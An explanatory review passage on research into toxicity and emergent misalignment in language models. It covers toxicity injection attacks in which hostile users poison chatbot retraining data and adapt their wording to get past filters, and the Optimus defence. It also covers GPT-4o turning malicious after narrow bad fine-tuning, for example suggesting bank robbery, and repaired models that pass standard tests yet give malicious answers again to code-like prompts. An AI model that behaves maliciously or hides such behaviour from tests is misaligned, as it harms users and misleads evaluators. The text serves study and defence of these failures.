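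The setting that removes nearly all toxicity also makes nearly all of the text unreadable. At the moderate setting (36 heads, strength 5), two people rated the outputs' toxicity at 0.184 on average, compared with 0.240 for the original model and 0.203 for the older way of choosing heads. The sample of 60 outputs is too small to tell whether the two steering methods differ.

Steering works only while it is switched on, so Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the selected heads and called this permanent unlearning. Fine-tuning alone lowered the toxicity score on ToxiGen from 0.250 to 0.220. However, the training objective rewards the heads for becoming better indicators of toxicity, which concentrates the toxic information in a few known places where steering can reach it more easily, rather than deleting it.

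### Retraining on toxic conversations

Developers often fine-tune a finished model on new conversations, which tests how well its good behaviour lasts. In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) studied chatbots that learn from their own users, as Tay did. Such a chatbot trains only on what users write, so that it doesn't reinforce its own mistakes, but this lets a hostile user write training examples directly.

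For ethical and practical reasons, the researchers used other chatbots as the users. Some of the conversations included a hostile user. After one round of retraining, the researchers measured the *response toxicity rate*, the percentage of messages that received a toxic reply. The table gives the rates for harmless messages when the hostile users were of the most damaging kind tested. The first chatbot is a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned on polite everyday dialogues.

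| Conversations with a hostile user | Small chatbot | BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 0.20% |
| 10% | 3.42% | 2.66% |
| 30% | 21.98% | 7.60% |

A few hostile users had little effect on replies to harmless messages, but when 30% of users were hostile, the small chatbot insulted people in more than a fifth of its replies. The true rates are probably higher, because the classifier that counted toxic replies misses about a third of them. Weeks and colleagues credit BlenderBot's resistance to its training on empathetic conversations, though it is also a larger model. Toxicity filters helped, but they were much less effective when hostile users adapted their wording to them.

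Safety training doesn't prevent this either. In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta had already trained to be harmless, on friendly small talk mixed with toxic exchanges. When 30% of the examples were openly offensive, the model answered 50.8% of toxic messages with a toxic reply, compared with 8.8% after small talk alone. When 10% were replies that agreed with a toxic message, expressed a prejudice or ignored signs that the user was at risk, the figure was 59.6%, compared with 13.1% after small talk alone. The model answered harmless messages with almost no toxicity, so a test on ordinary conversation would have missed the problem.

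Optimus, their defence, assumes that the developer can't identify all the toxic examples. A safety-trained language model first reads each exchange and says whether it would be safe to continue. If the answer is no, Optimus replaces the reply with a "healing" reply, either a canned apology or a new, empathetic answer to the message. The chatbot trains on the repaired data. Finally, DPO trains it to prefer each healing reply to the toxic one it replaced. The table shows the results for LLaMA-2-Chat with empathetic healing replies:

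| Training | Toxic replies, openly offensive data | Toxic replies, agreement, prejudice and risk | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No toxic data | 8.8% | 13.1% | 4.27 / 5.46 |
| Toxic data, no defence | 50.8% | 59.6% | 5.31 / 5.83 |
| Flagged examples deleted | 28.2% | 44.1% | – |
| Flagged replies replaced | 7.1% | 7.6% | 4.82 / 5.76 |
| Replaced, then DPO | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.22 / 6.11 |

Deleting the flagged examples left much of the toxicity, because the classifier missed some toxic examples and the model learned from them. Replacing the replies, as Xu and colleagues did in their "baked-in" training, worked far better. DPO reduced toxicity further but raised perplexity somewhat. It wasn't enough by itself, since the rate for the second kind of toxicity was 30.9% without the repaired training data.

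Cheruvu and colleagues say that the defence tolerates a classifier that misses 85% of one kind of toxicity. That is roughly true for prejudice and ignored risks, where the overall rate stayed at or below about 14%. But the overall rate was 46% when the classifier missed 85% of the replies that agreed with a toxic message, partly because agreement was the most common of the three kinds in the data. A failure this severe may be rare in practice, since Perspective caught 84.0% of the agreeing replies and OpenAI's moderation service caught 69.5%.

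Optimus also has to run again whenever the chatbot trains on new conversations. Its last step is DPO, which hid toxic behaviour without removing it in the models Lee and Yang studied. There is therefore little reason to expect the repaired model to resist new toxic data by itself.

### A toxic persona from bad advice

Training data can make a model hostile even when it contains no hostile words. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in one field at a time. After training on bad car maintenance advice, the model was asked for quick ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general malice *emergent misalignment*.

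The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations down into many separate features, many of which a person can interpret. They looked for features that became more active after the bad training and tested them by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature and observing how the model's answers change. The most influential feature, which they named the "toxic persona", activates on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that ask the model to play a character without rules. Strengthening it in the normal GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the retrained models suppressed them.

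The researchers think GPT-4o had learned many kinds of speaker from its original training text, some of them vicious. A vicious speaker is more likely to give bad car advice, so strengthening that persona is an easy way for training to fit the new data. The persona then affects every other subject as well. The feature became more active even when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the ordinary test still found no malicious answers, so developers could use the feature as an early warning.

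Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening one of them in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers malicious, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice. The web documents that most activated such features were often stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make the models malicious, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. During fine-tuning, a large amount of hostile web text may therefore be less dangerous than a smaller set of examples written as an assistant's answers.

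### Whether further training repairs the damage

Early results suggested that the damage was easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had begun giving malicious answers after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code. Malicious answers fell to 0.1%, which was a single doubtful case. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not quite returned to normal after 180 training steps.

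Later work suggests that such repairs can leave problems that standard tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) also trained models first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of a helpful and harmless assistant. The models passed the usual tests but gave malicious answers again when a question resembled the bad training data, for instance by asking for the answer as program code. Mixing good and bad data from the start had the same effect. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to 22.3% of questions in a code-like format and to less than 0.4% of the same questions in plain form.

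These results suggest that good training works best in the situations it covers. Training on secure code did more than training on health advice to stop the model from writing insecure code, and training on polite conversation made malicious answers to code-like questions rarer but did not eliminate them. Similarly, if a chatbot has learned from toxic exchanges, training it on friendly small talk might fix its small talk but only partly fix its replies to insults. Optimus partly avoids this problem by placing its healing replies after toxic messages.

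The speed of the repair is also in doubt. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to restore a model almost at once mostly because the good and bad answers differed in length. With the lengths matched, the researchers could make the same model malicious, repair it and make it malicious again, several times.
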